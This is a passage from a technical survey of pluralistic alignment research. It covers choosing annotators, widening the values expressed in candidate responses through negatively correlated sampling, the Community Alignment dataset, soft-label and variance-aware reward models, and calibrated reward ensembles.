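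Ding and colleagues then trained models with DPO on the mixture of real and guessed labels and compared them with two reference models, one trained only on guesses and the other only on real labels. With real labels for a fifth of the comparisons, WAPA closed 75% to 86% of the gap between the reference models in average predictive accuracy, compared with 50% to 59% for BAL-PM and 40% to 49% for entropy. The improvement also held for profiles that the model had never seen in training. In absolute terms, WAPA's lead over BAL-PM was a modest 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, which implies that the gap between the reference models is only about one or two points.

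Training also shrank the effect of the priorities almost to nothing in these experiments, even though giving one group more of the budget visibly improves that group's labels. In the two regions where the researchers tried four settings, each utility measure varied by at most 0.13 points between settings for profiles seen in training, while WAPA led random selection and entropy by at least 0.37 points. One likely reason for the small effect is that a single model learns from all the profiles together, so better labels for one person also improve predictions for similar people.

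These results are more relevant to steerable pluralism than to the other two forms, because the model receives a profile and must predict that person's preference. Predicting a choice between two responses is easier than writing a good one, so Ding and colleagues also ran a small test in which 13 people ranked generated responses by how well they suited a given profile. WAPA's average rank was 2.30, nearly the same as the 2.31 of the model trained entirely on real labels and better than the 2.75 of random selection. The fully labelled model ranked first more often, though (38% against 27%). The profiles were fictional, and so were the "real" labels, which came from the dataset rather than from newly recruited annotators, so nobody in the experiment could judge whether the model had represented their own views.

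## Giving annotators real alternatives to choose from

Choosing annotators carefully achieves little if the responses they compare all express the same values. If all four replies to the grieving user are secular, religious annotators still have to pick one, and will probably choose the warmest. The dataset then shows that religious and secular people both like warmth, and anyone who analyses it will conclude that the two groups agree.

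Developers usually have language models write the candidate responses. In a study that appeared in July 2025 and then at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured how narrow a range of values those models express and tested an easy way to widen it.

### Two dimensions of human values

Zhang and colleagues used two dimensions to describe the values a response expresses. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived these dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey.

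- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** Traditional values stress religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give more weight to reason and individual autonomy, and go with greater acceptance of social change.
- **Survival versus self-expression values.** Survival values put economic and physical security first, and go with low trust and little tolerance of outsiders. Self-expression values favour environmental protection, gender equality, LGBTQ+ equality and a say in political decisions.

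The researchers considered the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, individualism versus collectivism, and views on gender roles. To choose among them, they ran an exploratory study with about 200 people in each of five countries. Participants could describe their own reply if none of the supplied ones suited them. The Inglehart–Welzel dimensions divided people most clearly.

### What 15,000 people chose

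For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with each sample matching the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a funny wedding toast to a groom the user once dated. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. For each prompt, participants chose one of four short replies. The researchers had picked three by hand, one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was the default reply of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

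People scored 0 for choosing the traditional or survival reply, 0.5 for the balanced reply, and 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression reply. Each person's position on a dimension is their average score. In every country the scores peaked near the middle, but many people fell into each of the four quadrants.

The countries hardly differed from one another. People's answers to questions about God or abortion differ between societies along Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions, but their judgments of a chatbot's travel tips apparently do not. Tuning a separate model for each country would therefore capture little of the disagreement this survey found.

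The scores exclude every choice of the default reply, which participants picked 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Picking at random would give 25%. Zhang and colleagues exclude these choices because the default reply usually leans towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so participants often had two options at that end of the scale and one at the other. Including them shifts the scores towards self-expression, though a sizeable group in every country remains on the survival side. Even so, Americans picked the default reply more often than the three alternatives combined, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models fail most people.

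The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. An average American participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions and picked something other than the default on five or six of them, or two or three per dimension. Chance matters a great deal with so few choices. Someone with no leaning, who made three random picks from the curated replies, would score one-third or lower 37% of the time. The survey is good evidence that people don't all choose the same kind of reply, but it probably overstates how consistently individuals differ.

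### How uniform the models' answers are

Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. All date from spring 2025 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, and GPT-4o judged which way each answer leaned compared with the survey's balanced reply. On the survey's hand-labelled replies, it was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on language and dimension.

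In English, nearly every model fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. To compare models with people, the researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. These people made up 41% of the total, the basis for the paper's statement that the models' English responses align with 41% of human preferences.

The 41% figure describes how far two sets of averages overlap, not the share of people the models satisfy. The averages also measure slightly different things. A person scores 1 on a prompt only by choosing the reply at the far end of the scale, while a model scores 1 for any reply that the judge considers even slightly more secular than the balanced one. A mild but constant lean is therefore enough to put a model in the far corner.

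The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some models moved to the traditional and survival side. When asked for an introduction to a paper on Wikipedia's importance, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but about free access and saving time in Hindi.

Other research on uniformity measures how similar answers are overall, rather than which values they express. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and found that different models often give remarkably similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the earlier paper used too easy a comparison. It compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, and answers to the same prompt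 naturally have a lot in common. Some of the effect survives their reanalysis, and they leave open whether the broader claim is true. Their objection applies less to Zhang and colleagues, who check whether specific values appear at all.

### Why four samples can miss a common view

Most preference datasets get their candidate responses by temperature sampling, in which a model answers the same prompt several times without seeing its earlier answers. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of each word is. Averaged over the models, only 15% of sets of four responses sampled at temperature 1 included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included at least one that expressed survival values. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, since different wording can express the same values.

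A short calculation gives a sense of how rarely the models must express these values. If a share p of a model's responses are traditional, the chance that four independent responses include at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^4.$$

Coverage of 15% for traditional values implies that p, the probability that a single response expresses them, is about 4%. For survival values, coverage of 30% implies a p of about 8.5%. At 4%, a developer would need 23 responses per prompt to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one, far more than an annotator could reasonably compare.

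The calculation assumes that each response is an independent draw and that p is the same for every model and prompt. Temperature sampling makes the draws independent, but p still varies, because a wedding toast invites traditional values more than a question about electronics does. At the extreme, models would always express traditional values on 15% of the prompts and never on the others. Coverage would still be 15%, but so would the average p. The true average is therefore between 4% and 15% for traditional values, and between 8.5% and 30% for survival values. The more p varies between prompts, the less a developer gains from drawing extra samples.

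### Asking for different replies together

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of response in a candidate set makes similar ones less likely. There are formal tools for this, such as determinantal point processes, which assign low probability to sets of similar items. The researchers instead simply asked one model to write all four candidates in a single answer, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values."

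The coverage of both neglected values rose considerably:

| Share of sets with at least one response expressing | Independent sampling | Negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional values | 15% | 60% |
| Survival values | 30% | 53% |

The instruction mentions neither dimension, so the models were not simply told to sound traditional. In one of the paper's examples, a user is procrastinating and wants to chat. When GPT-4o writes four replies independently, they all agree cheerfully and ask what is on the user's mind. When it writes the four together, one suggests talking through the task, another proposes starting it for just five minutes, and a third defends slowing down as valuable in itself.

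Higher coverage alone does not prove that the responses are negatively correlated. Independent draws would also reach 60% if a fifth of all responses were traditional, and the request for diverse values may have raised that share directly. The distinction hardly matters to someone building a dataset, because the missing views appear either way. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably makes models' responses more varied.

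*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar technique called verbalized sampling. The model lists several responses with a probability for each, and a program draws from the list. The guide attributes part of the uniformity to typicality bias, the tendency of annotators to prefer text that sounds familiar. Training on their choices could make a model's responses less varied. If the developer then uses that model to write candidates for the next dataset, the range of views could shrink further with each round.

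### Testing whether models can learn the missing values

To find out whether better candidates lead to better training, Zhang and colleagues took the opening prompts of PRISM's conversations, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and prepared three versions of the candidate sets:

- independent responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct
- PRISM's original responses, which came independently from 21 models, all older than the 21 in the survey
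- responses that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote together, using negatively correlated sampling

The researchers discarded the choices of PRISM's participants. Instead, a GPT-4o judge chose the response in each set that best expressed a given value, such as traditional values, and marked the others as rejected. The researchers repeated this for each of four values and trained separate models on the results.

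They tested four methods on two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Prompt steering added ten prompts and their chosen responses to the model's context without changing its weights. The other three methods were SFT, DPO and GRPO, with DPO and GRPO both starting from the SFT model. The same judge then compared each adapted model's answers with those of the original model. A win rate of 50% means the adapted model expresses the value no more strongly than the original.

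Averaging the published results for the three fine-tuning methods and both model sizes gives the following win rates:

| Value to learn | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 51% | 61% |
| Traditional | 52% | 56% | 78% |
| Self-expression | 56% | 56% | 80% |
| Survival | 52% | 62% | 81% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the improvement as a rise from near chance to around 70–90%. The individual results with negatively correlated candidates range from 55% to 96%, with 16 of the 24 between 70% and 90%. Secular-rational values improved least, probably because the original models already leaned that way. Using 21 models instead of one helped somewhat with survival and traditional values, but much less than asking one model for four different answers.

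When the candidates are similar, SFT, DPO and GRPO fail for different reasons. With SFT, if even the most traditional of four candidates is secular, the model learns to write what it would have written anyway. With DPO, the researchers chose a winner arbitrarily when the judge rated two candidates equally, so those pairs don't push the model in a consistent direction. With GRPO, the judge compares the model's new responses with a candidate from the dataset. If all the new responses to a prompt earn the same reward, none is above the group's average, and the model learns nothing from them.

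The GRPO comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers often gave models trained on independent candidates a larger KL penalty, which limits how much a model can change. They did this because those models tended to collapse into refusals, and some answered "no" to almost everything. But the gap remains where the penalties were equal. With a penalty of 0.1, the smaller model reached 51% on traditional values when trained on independent candidates from one model and 83% when trained on negatively correlated ones. DPO used the same penalty for all three kinds of candidates and shows a similar gap.

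Prompt steering benefited much less. With negatively correlated candidates, it reached 77% and 86% on self-expression, but only 43% to 59% on the other three values. On survival values with the smaller model, it did worse than with PRISM's original responses (43% against 49%). This was the only one of the 32 combinations of value, method and model in which negatively correlated candidates did not do better.

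### What a GPT-4o judge can and cannot establish

GPT-4o both labelled the data and scored the results, so the experiment isolates the effect of the candidates. GPT-4o agreed with hand labels 85.8% of the time on the first dimension and 78.3% on the second, but its mistakes do not undermine the main comparison, which tested whether a model could learn GPT-4o's standard from its choices. The model mostly could not when the candidates were independent.

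The same design means that the experiment contains no disagreement, because every label in effect comes from a single annotator who cares about only one value. A human annotator who prefers a religious condolence also cares whether it is well written, and may reject it if it sounds preachy. Real choices therefore probably carry a weaker signal about values, and we can't tell from these results how much a model would learn from it.

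The win rate also measures only how often an answer leans further towards a value, not how far it leans or whether anyone would want that answer. For example, the judge's definition of survival values links them to ethnocentrism and low tolerance, so a model could win by becoming more hostile to foreigners, which few of the people who chose security-minded replies in the survey were asking for.

Candidates can also caricature the values they are meant to represent. In the procrastination example, one of Llama's negatively correlated replies begins by saying that it comes from someone who values productivity. After training on such candidates for secular-rational values, a Llama model began its answer about organic food by announcing a scientific perspective. People with traditional values seldom begin by stating them. When Zhang and colleagues later built their own dataset, they added an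 instruction not to start with such phrases.

Each trained model in the experiment also leans towards one end of one dimension on every prompt. A model that always gives the traditional answer is no more pluralistic than one that always gives the secular answer, and Zhang and colleagues do not recommend deploying either. Their results bear on steerable pluralism, because a developer can't steer a model towards a value it didn't learn from the training data. They did not test Overton or distributional pluralism.

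The researchers consider their negative result stronger than their positive one. They measured only two broad, well-known dimensions, both chosen in advance. This is enough to show that ordinary candidate sets leave out important views, but not that negatively correlated sampling brings in everything that matters. The method also relies on the generating model to supply the diversity, so any view the model never produces will still be missing.

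### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. (Their 2025 workshop paper reported almost 200,000, before a second round of recruitment.) About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, an annotator chose the best of four responses by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the first turn of a conversation, one of the four was the default reply and the other three came from negatively correlated sampling. In later turns, all four did.

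Annotators were told to follow only their own opinions, and they also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. With this many comparisons per person, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) could estimate separate preferences for 2,387 people, each with at least 20 responses.

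At least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts, whereas each PRISM prompt has only one judge. However, these shared prompts are mostly tame because the researchers had Llama generate them and told it to avoid politics, human rights, health and several other sensitive subjects. Annotators could raise politics or religion in their own prompts, but the researchers did not plan the same overlap between judges for those. The prompts with the most votes therefore give people the least reason to disagree about values. *PLURAL* (2026), which uses the Indian and Brazilian data as a baseline, keeps only the prompts that annotators wrote, because the supplied ones may carry no clear signal about values.

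Recruitment was also harder than the researchers had expected. Of the Indian annotators, 69% are men and 74% are under 35. People over 55 had trouble with the annotation software and needed help by video call. Annotators had to know some English to read the instructions, which probably made it harder to recruit people with less education. Zhang and colleagues identified a subset of 2,215 people that comes within ten percentage points of its targets for age, gender and ethnicity in every country, but could not balance it on education.

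### What later studies found in the data

Having one model write every candidate prevents reward models from relying on which language model wrote a response. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found that reward models relied heavily on this shortcut in PRISM. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, they trained small reward models on 25 different selections of each dataset and compared predictions for a pair when it was in the training data and when it was not. A reward model that uses this shortcut may learn to favour a familiar style instead of the content people wanted.

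Community Alignment lacks that clue, but Verhoeven and colleagues found the remaining differences between candidates subtle and hard to characterise. Many of the features they measured concern tone, length and politeness, so their analysis may have missed differences in values. The reward models were also much worse at predicting the choices of people with at most a secondary education when those people were absent from the training data. Nearly all of this group came from the second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models were memorising a quirk of how the dataset was built.

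*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with Zhang and colleagues' study, examined whether annotators reward flattery. A language model rated how strongly each response validated the user's claims. The share of pairs in which annotators preferred the more validating response exceeded the share in which they preferred the less validating one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, and by 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on models' responses. In Community Alignment, the gap was only 1.5 points.

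Similar candidates explain part of this contrast, since the two responses were equally validating in 70% of Community Alignment's pairs. In the remaining pairs, annotators preferred the more validating response about 52% of the time, compared with 59% in the other two datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the annotation procedure also contributes, because people who are asked about their values may judge differently from people comparing chatbots for themselves. The three datasets also differ in their annotators, prompts and candidates, so the comparison can't show how much negatively correlated sampling contributed to the contrast.

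More varied candidates do not make up for an uneven pool of annotators. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with ordinary DPO on the English part of Community Alignment and measured how much more probable the model made each person's preferred response than the rejected one. The margin tended to be smaller for education groups with fewer annotators, and the same was true in PRISM. This study and the other later ones do not repeat the comparison between independent and negatively correlated candidates, so the evidence that the method improves training still comes from the experiment with the GPT-4o judge.

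## What the split of votes on a comparison can teach

Annotators often disagree when they have real alternatives to choose from. A dataset can record this disagreement only if several people judge the same comparison and the developer keeps the vote counts. Suppose ten people compare two replies to the grieving user, and six choose the secular reply (A) while four choose the religious one (B). The soft label is A's share of the votes, 0.6.

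### How a 60–40 vote sets the reward

For a soft label p, Bradley–Terry training adjusts the reward gap Δ = r(A) − r(B) to minimise

$$L(\Delta) = -p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The slope of this loss is σ(Δ) − p. With p = 0.6, the slope is zero when σ(Δ) = 0.6, which gives the earlier gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A majority label sets p to 1, so the slope, σ(Δ) − 1, is negative at every finite gap. Training can therefore always lower the loss by widening the gap between the two rewards. Only something other than the label, such as the end of training or the effect of other comparisons, stops the gap from growing.

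Suppose 60% of voters prefer reply A to reply B, and a reward model finishes training with A scored 3 points above B. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that gap to a 95% chance that A wins. The model's loss on the actual votes is 1.25, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by scoring the two replies equally. The correct gap would give a loss of 0.67.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained reward models with both kinds of label and confirmed that soft labels produce smaller gaps. They also used the Brier score, a mean squared error, to measure how well the predicted probabilities matched the labels on two benchmarks. Soft labels did better in three of the four comparisons. With the HelpSteer3 dataset, they did slightly better on both benchmarks (0.169 against 0.178, and 0.267 against 0.285). With the MultiPref dataset, they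 did better on one benchmark (0.236 against 0.295) and worse on the other (0.209 against 0.194).

A split from a handful of people is unreliable. If 60% of a large population prefers A, a panel of five still has a 32% chance of a majority for B. A panel of four votes unanimously about 16% of the time, and the soft label then widens the gap without limit, as a majority label would. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found that in image classification with only a few votes per image, training on one vote at a time worked better than training on the observed split. The two methods did equally well when the full distribution was known.

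### Disagreement as an end in itself

Researchers in language processing call legitimate disagreement between annotators "human label variation". The term excludes slips such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, describe how attitudes to this disagreement have changed. When most tasks, such as labelling the nouns in a sentence, had one right answer, researchers discarded disagreement as noise. As they moved on to tasks like detecting hate speech, some began to treat it as a signal that could improve a model's performance. Xu and colleagues want developers to go further and treat it as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself.

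The last two attitudes lead to different decisions when keeping disagreement doesn't improve benchmark scores. A developer who values it only as a signal would drop it. Xu and colleagues would keep it, because people now ask language models for advice, and the models can influence their decisions and political beliefs. They recommend recruiting annotators the way survey researchers recruit respondents, publishing each person's labels, and collecting ratings and rankings as well as pairwise choices. When a system must reach a single decision, they suggest recording the dissent alongside it, as courts do.

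The soft label is 0.5 both when everyone is indifferent between two responses and when half the annotators strongly prefer each one. Only the second case involves a conflict, so a dataset should let people declare a tie and should store ties separately.

A split can also arise between people who find both responses acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three people per prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses won majority approval, and picking a single winner would discard all but one of them. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce the same result on about 80% of prompts. Their written reasons are stronger evidence, because participants often defended a discarded response on coherent local or cultural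 grounds.

Xu and colleagues argue from values rather than from a new experiment, and they acknowledge that keeping variation costs money. They also do not settle which disagreements matter most. A divided vote on a religious condolence reveals more about conflicting viewpoints than one on bullet points.

### What annotators actually disagree about

Most of the disagreement in two widely used datasets is more like disagreement over bullet points. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who are not the Community Alignment team, obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two domain experts. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, and three to five people rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Excluding cases where people expressed only ties or slight preferences, annotators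 disagreed on 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The original HelpSteer2 release had excluded the most disputed examples.

The researchers read samples of the contested comparisons and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. One comparison can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
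| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. Even the error category includes cases where people noticed the same flaw but weighed it differently. But the table is discouraging for a developer interested in conflicting viewpoints, because a model that learned these splits perfectly would mostly learn that people differ in how long they like answers to be. The prompts came mainly from ordinary requests to chatbots, and only the refusal categories come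 close to a dispute about values.

### Why reward models miss contested comparisons

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models and tested them on 500 new comparisons from each dataset. Ideally, a reward model would leave a large gap between the scores of two responses when people agree on which is better, and a small gap when they don't. The researchers measured this with the AUROC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen contested comparison as more contested than a randomly chosen one that people agree on. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

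Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual vote barely changed these scores (0.438 and 0.489), although it is equivalent to training on the soft label. On MultiPref comparisons where people agreed, training on every vote lowered the average probability assigned to the chosen response from 0.79 to 0.67. The model became less confident overall without learning which comparisons called for less confidence.

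The 60–40 calculation gives the best gap only for a comparison in the training data. For a new comparison, the model must predict from the text alone whether people will disagree, and the text may offer few clues. In a related task, detecting sexism in Arabic comments, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found that models trained on soft labels beat a simple word-frequency baseline at identifying contested comments by only 0.01 to 0.08 AUROC.

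Zhang and colleagues did better with a reward model that predicts both the average reward for each response and the variance, or how much people's opinions of it differ. They trained it on the full distribution of votes, including ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences. Its AUROC was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual preferences as accurately as Bradley–Terry did. A model that predicted the distribution of HelpSteer2's five-point ratings reached 0.648. Both models improved the detection of disagreement, but they still detect it weakly.

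Fang and colleagues point out another problem with models of this kind. Comparisons alone cannot fix the scale of the averages and standard deviations, because doubling them all leaves every predicted vote unchanged. To set the scale, they add two labels per response, which record whether its quality clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars are at 0 and 1, a response that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time must have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

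With the extra labels, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 73% to between 78% and 82% for models trained on MultiPref. But the labels came from another reward model or a language model acting as judge, not a group of people. Part of the improvement may come from adding a second model's judgments, and the estimated spread may not match how much humans disagree.

### Several reward functions that vote like the annotators

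A single reward function can express a 60–40 split among annotators only as a small difference between the two responses' scores. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training several reward functions whose rankings can differ. If three out of five equally weighted functions score response A higher and two score response B higher, they reproduce the annotators' split. Each function can then score one response much higher than the other, and each can be used to train a separate language model.

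For each comparison, let p* be the share of annotators who prefer the first response and p̂ the total weight of the reward functions that score it higher. The weighted set of reward functions is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p*)² over comparisons is at most ε. The definition uses only the split of votes on each comparison, not annotators' identities or demographic groups.

Halpern and colleagues prove that ⌈1/(4ε)⌉ reward functions are enough for a population of any size. In the proof, they choose k annotators at random and give each one's reward function equal weight. On any comparison, the sample's average squared error is p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one choice of annotators must do as well as the average. Twenty-five functions are therefore enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points (ε = 0.01), and eight are enough for about 18 points.

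The theorem guarantees that a good small set exists, but it can't be used to find one because annotators' complete reward functions are unknown. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even with a single prompt and exact vote shares. Halpern and colleagues also prove that removing the most extreme functions worsens calibration by only a limited amount, so a set need not include a viewpoint that almost everyone rejects.

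In practice they build the set one function at a time.

1. They train a first reward model on the vote shares, using squared error.
2. For each comparison, they subtract the current set's split from the annotators' split. If 60% chose A and the only reward model so far favours A, the remainder is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.
3. They train the next reward model on these remainders. The negative value pushes it towards B on this comparison.
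4. They add it to the set, choose new weights for all the members and repeat.

They tested this with up to eight reward models, each based on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets. Human annotators supplied the votes for MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries. For the fourth dataset, PersonalLLM, ten existing reward models supplied the votes instead. On new prompts, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible score for a single function that always sides with the majority. The benefit levelled off at around six.

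That benchmark is easy to beat when votes are close. On a 60–40 comparison, a function that always predicts the majority choice has a squared error of 0.16, while two equally weighted functions that make opposite predictions have an error of 0.01. In MultiPref, the average majority is just 63%. The benchmark also treats a single reward function's prediction as all or nothing. A Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels could predict a 60% probability for the same comparison and have no error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that several reward functions predict votes better than one soft-label model. Their advantage should appear later, when strong optimisation turns even a small reward gap into a near-certain answer, as described earlier for small values of β.

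### What matching pairs leaves open

Even perfect pairwise calibration does not ensure that a model gives each answer as often as the population would. In the car-free streets example, two different mixtures of rankings produce the same split of votes on every pair.

| Ranking, from first to last | Residents | Another calibrated mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion, exemptions, status quo | 50% | 30% |
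| Exemptions, expansion, status quo | 15% | 35% |
| Exemptions, status quo, expansion | 15% | 15% |
| Status quo, exemptions, expansion | 20% | 0% |
| Status quo, expansion, exemptions | 0% | 20% |

Yet half of the residents rank expansion first, while half of the second mixture ranks exemptions first. A system that answered by picking a reward function at random from the second mixture would be 0.2 away from the residents in total variation distance. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which arises because pairwise votes alone cannot identify the distribution of preferences. Pooled votes also cannot show which choices came from the same person.

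Halpern and colleagues suggest a use for each form of pluralism. A system could show the answers of all its models, pick the one that suits a user, or choose one at random according to the weights. The researchers tested none of these uses. Rather than train the separate language models, they used each reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 100 answers that one language model had already written in response to prompts from PRISM.

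The chosen answers differ less than one would expect from distinct viewpoints. In the published example, which asks whether the Bible is based on facts, each of the five reward models selected a cautious, neutral answer. Some answers emphasize the Bible's spiritual value, others emphasize the historical evidence, and one is a single short sentence. This is roughly what one would expect, since the reward models were trained on disagreements about length and style and the candidates all came from one model.

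### Soft votes in DPO

*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) trains the language model directly on the split of votes. Its loss is DPO with a soft label, in which μ multiplies the usual loss and 1 − μ multiplies the loss with the two responses swapped.

The method computes the weight from more than the share of votes. It first turns each vote into a range of three numbers, so that "A is slightly better" becomes 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. It then combines the annotators' ranges, giving little weight to people far from the consensus, and merges criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, giving more weight to those where annotators agree. Discounting dissenters is hard to reconcile with the stated aim of preserving minority preferences. If three people say A is clearly better (0.9) and one says B is (0.1), a plain average is 0.70. With the published settings, the dissenter's weight falls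 from 25% to about 7%, and the target rises to roughly 0.84.

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MultiPref and tested it on 200 comparisons where annotators agreed and 200 where they disagreed. They compared it with models trained on majority labels using ordinary DPO and SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model.

| Model | Accuracy on agreed pairs | Closeness to 50–50 on contested pairs | AUROC |
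|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 72.5% | 0.920 | 0.726 |
| DPO | 79.5% | 0.900 | 0.751 |
| SimPO | 89.5% | 0.597 | 0.746 |
| FGD-Align | 90.0% | 0.921 | 0.812 |

The middle column is one minus the average distance between the model's predicted probability and 0.5. It rewards predictions near 50–50 rather than calibrated ones, so a model that correctly predicts a 75–25 split scores worse than one that always predicts 50–50. The untuned model scores almost as well as FGD-Align on this measure. The more meaningful result is that FGD-Align learned the preferences people agreed on without becoming overconfident about the contested ones, whereas SimPO became overconfident.

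Uniform smoothing, which gives every pair the same softened label, reached an accuracy of at most 74% and an AUROC of at most 0.554. This supports using the actual votes. However, Pan and colleagues report no test against the plain share of votes, so it is unclear how much their more elaborate weighting contributes. Their untuned model also separated contested from agreed pairs far better than Zhang and colleagues' reward models did on the same dataset, presumably because the two studies selected and scored the pairs differently.

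*SP^2DPO* (2026) also varies the strength of DPO for each pair, but bases it on several language models' ratings of how large and how certain the difference is. This may help with noisy data, but it replaces the human vote with the models' ratings of a disagreement.

### Effects on the answers themselves

All the results so far concern how a model scores or chooses between existing responses. There is much less evidence about what a tuned model writes.

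Pan and colleagues measured how varied the models' answers were on prompts that had divided annotators. Of the two-word sequences in the answers, 29% were distinct before tuning, 23% after DPO, under 1% after SimPO and 44% after FGD-Align. Soft votes apparently prevented the loss of variety that majority labels can cause. But answers can differ in wording and still express the same view, so this is at best indirect evidence of distributional pluralism.

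Fang and colleagues used their reward models to train a small Llama model and to select the best of several answers. A larger reward model scored the results, and their method did better than the alternatives. Scores improved further when the selection penalised responses with a high predicted variance. This penalty is a sensible way to find answers with broad appeal, but it makes the selection less likely to choose answers expressing views that some people value highly and others reject.

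*RE-PO* (2025) takes the opposite approach to disagreement in the same MultiPref data. It estimates how reliable each of the 227 annotators is and gives less weight to the labels of those it rates less reliable. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers, a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1% with this method, and a Mistral model gained 3 points.

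Judge models tend to pick winners even when people are divided. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's contested comparisons and 73.1% of those where annotators agreed. Where annotators split over whether a model should comply or refuse, it favoured the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A method that suppresses minority votes can therefore do well with such a judge even if the dissenters weren't wrong.

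### Telling disagreement from error

Still, some votes deserve less trust. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether people have a preference before deciding how to combine preferences. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot, influenced by wording and order.

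Ghafouri and colleagues mainly test whether annotators are consistent. An annotator who disagrees with everyone else but gives the same answer a month later, or when the question is reworded, probably holds a minority view, while one whose answers change each time may have no settled view. Using PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, they found that inconsistency biased the results instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm judgement on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

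These figures show that the choice of filter matters, but not that the filtered result is correct. Someone torn between two values may also answer inconsistently, and Ghafouri and colleagues would keep such answers but give them less weight. Consistency checks also miss cases where people interpret the question differently, which a clearer question would fix. For example, one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, yet both can answer consistently.

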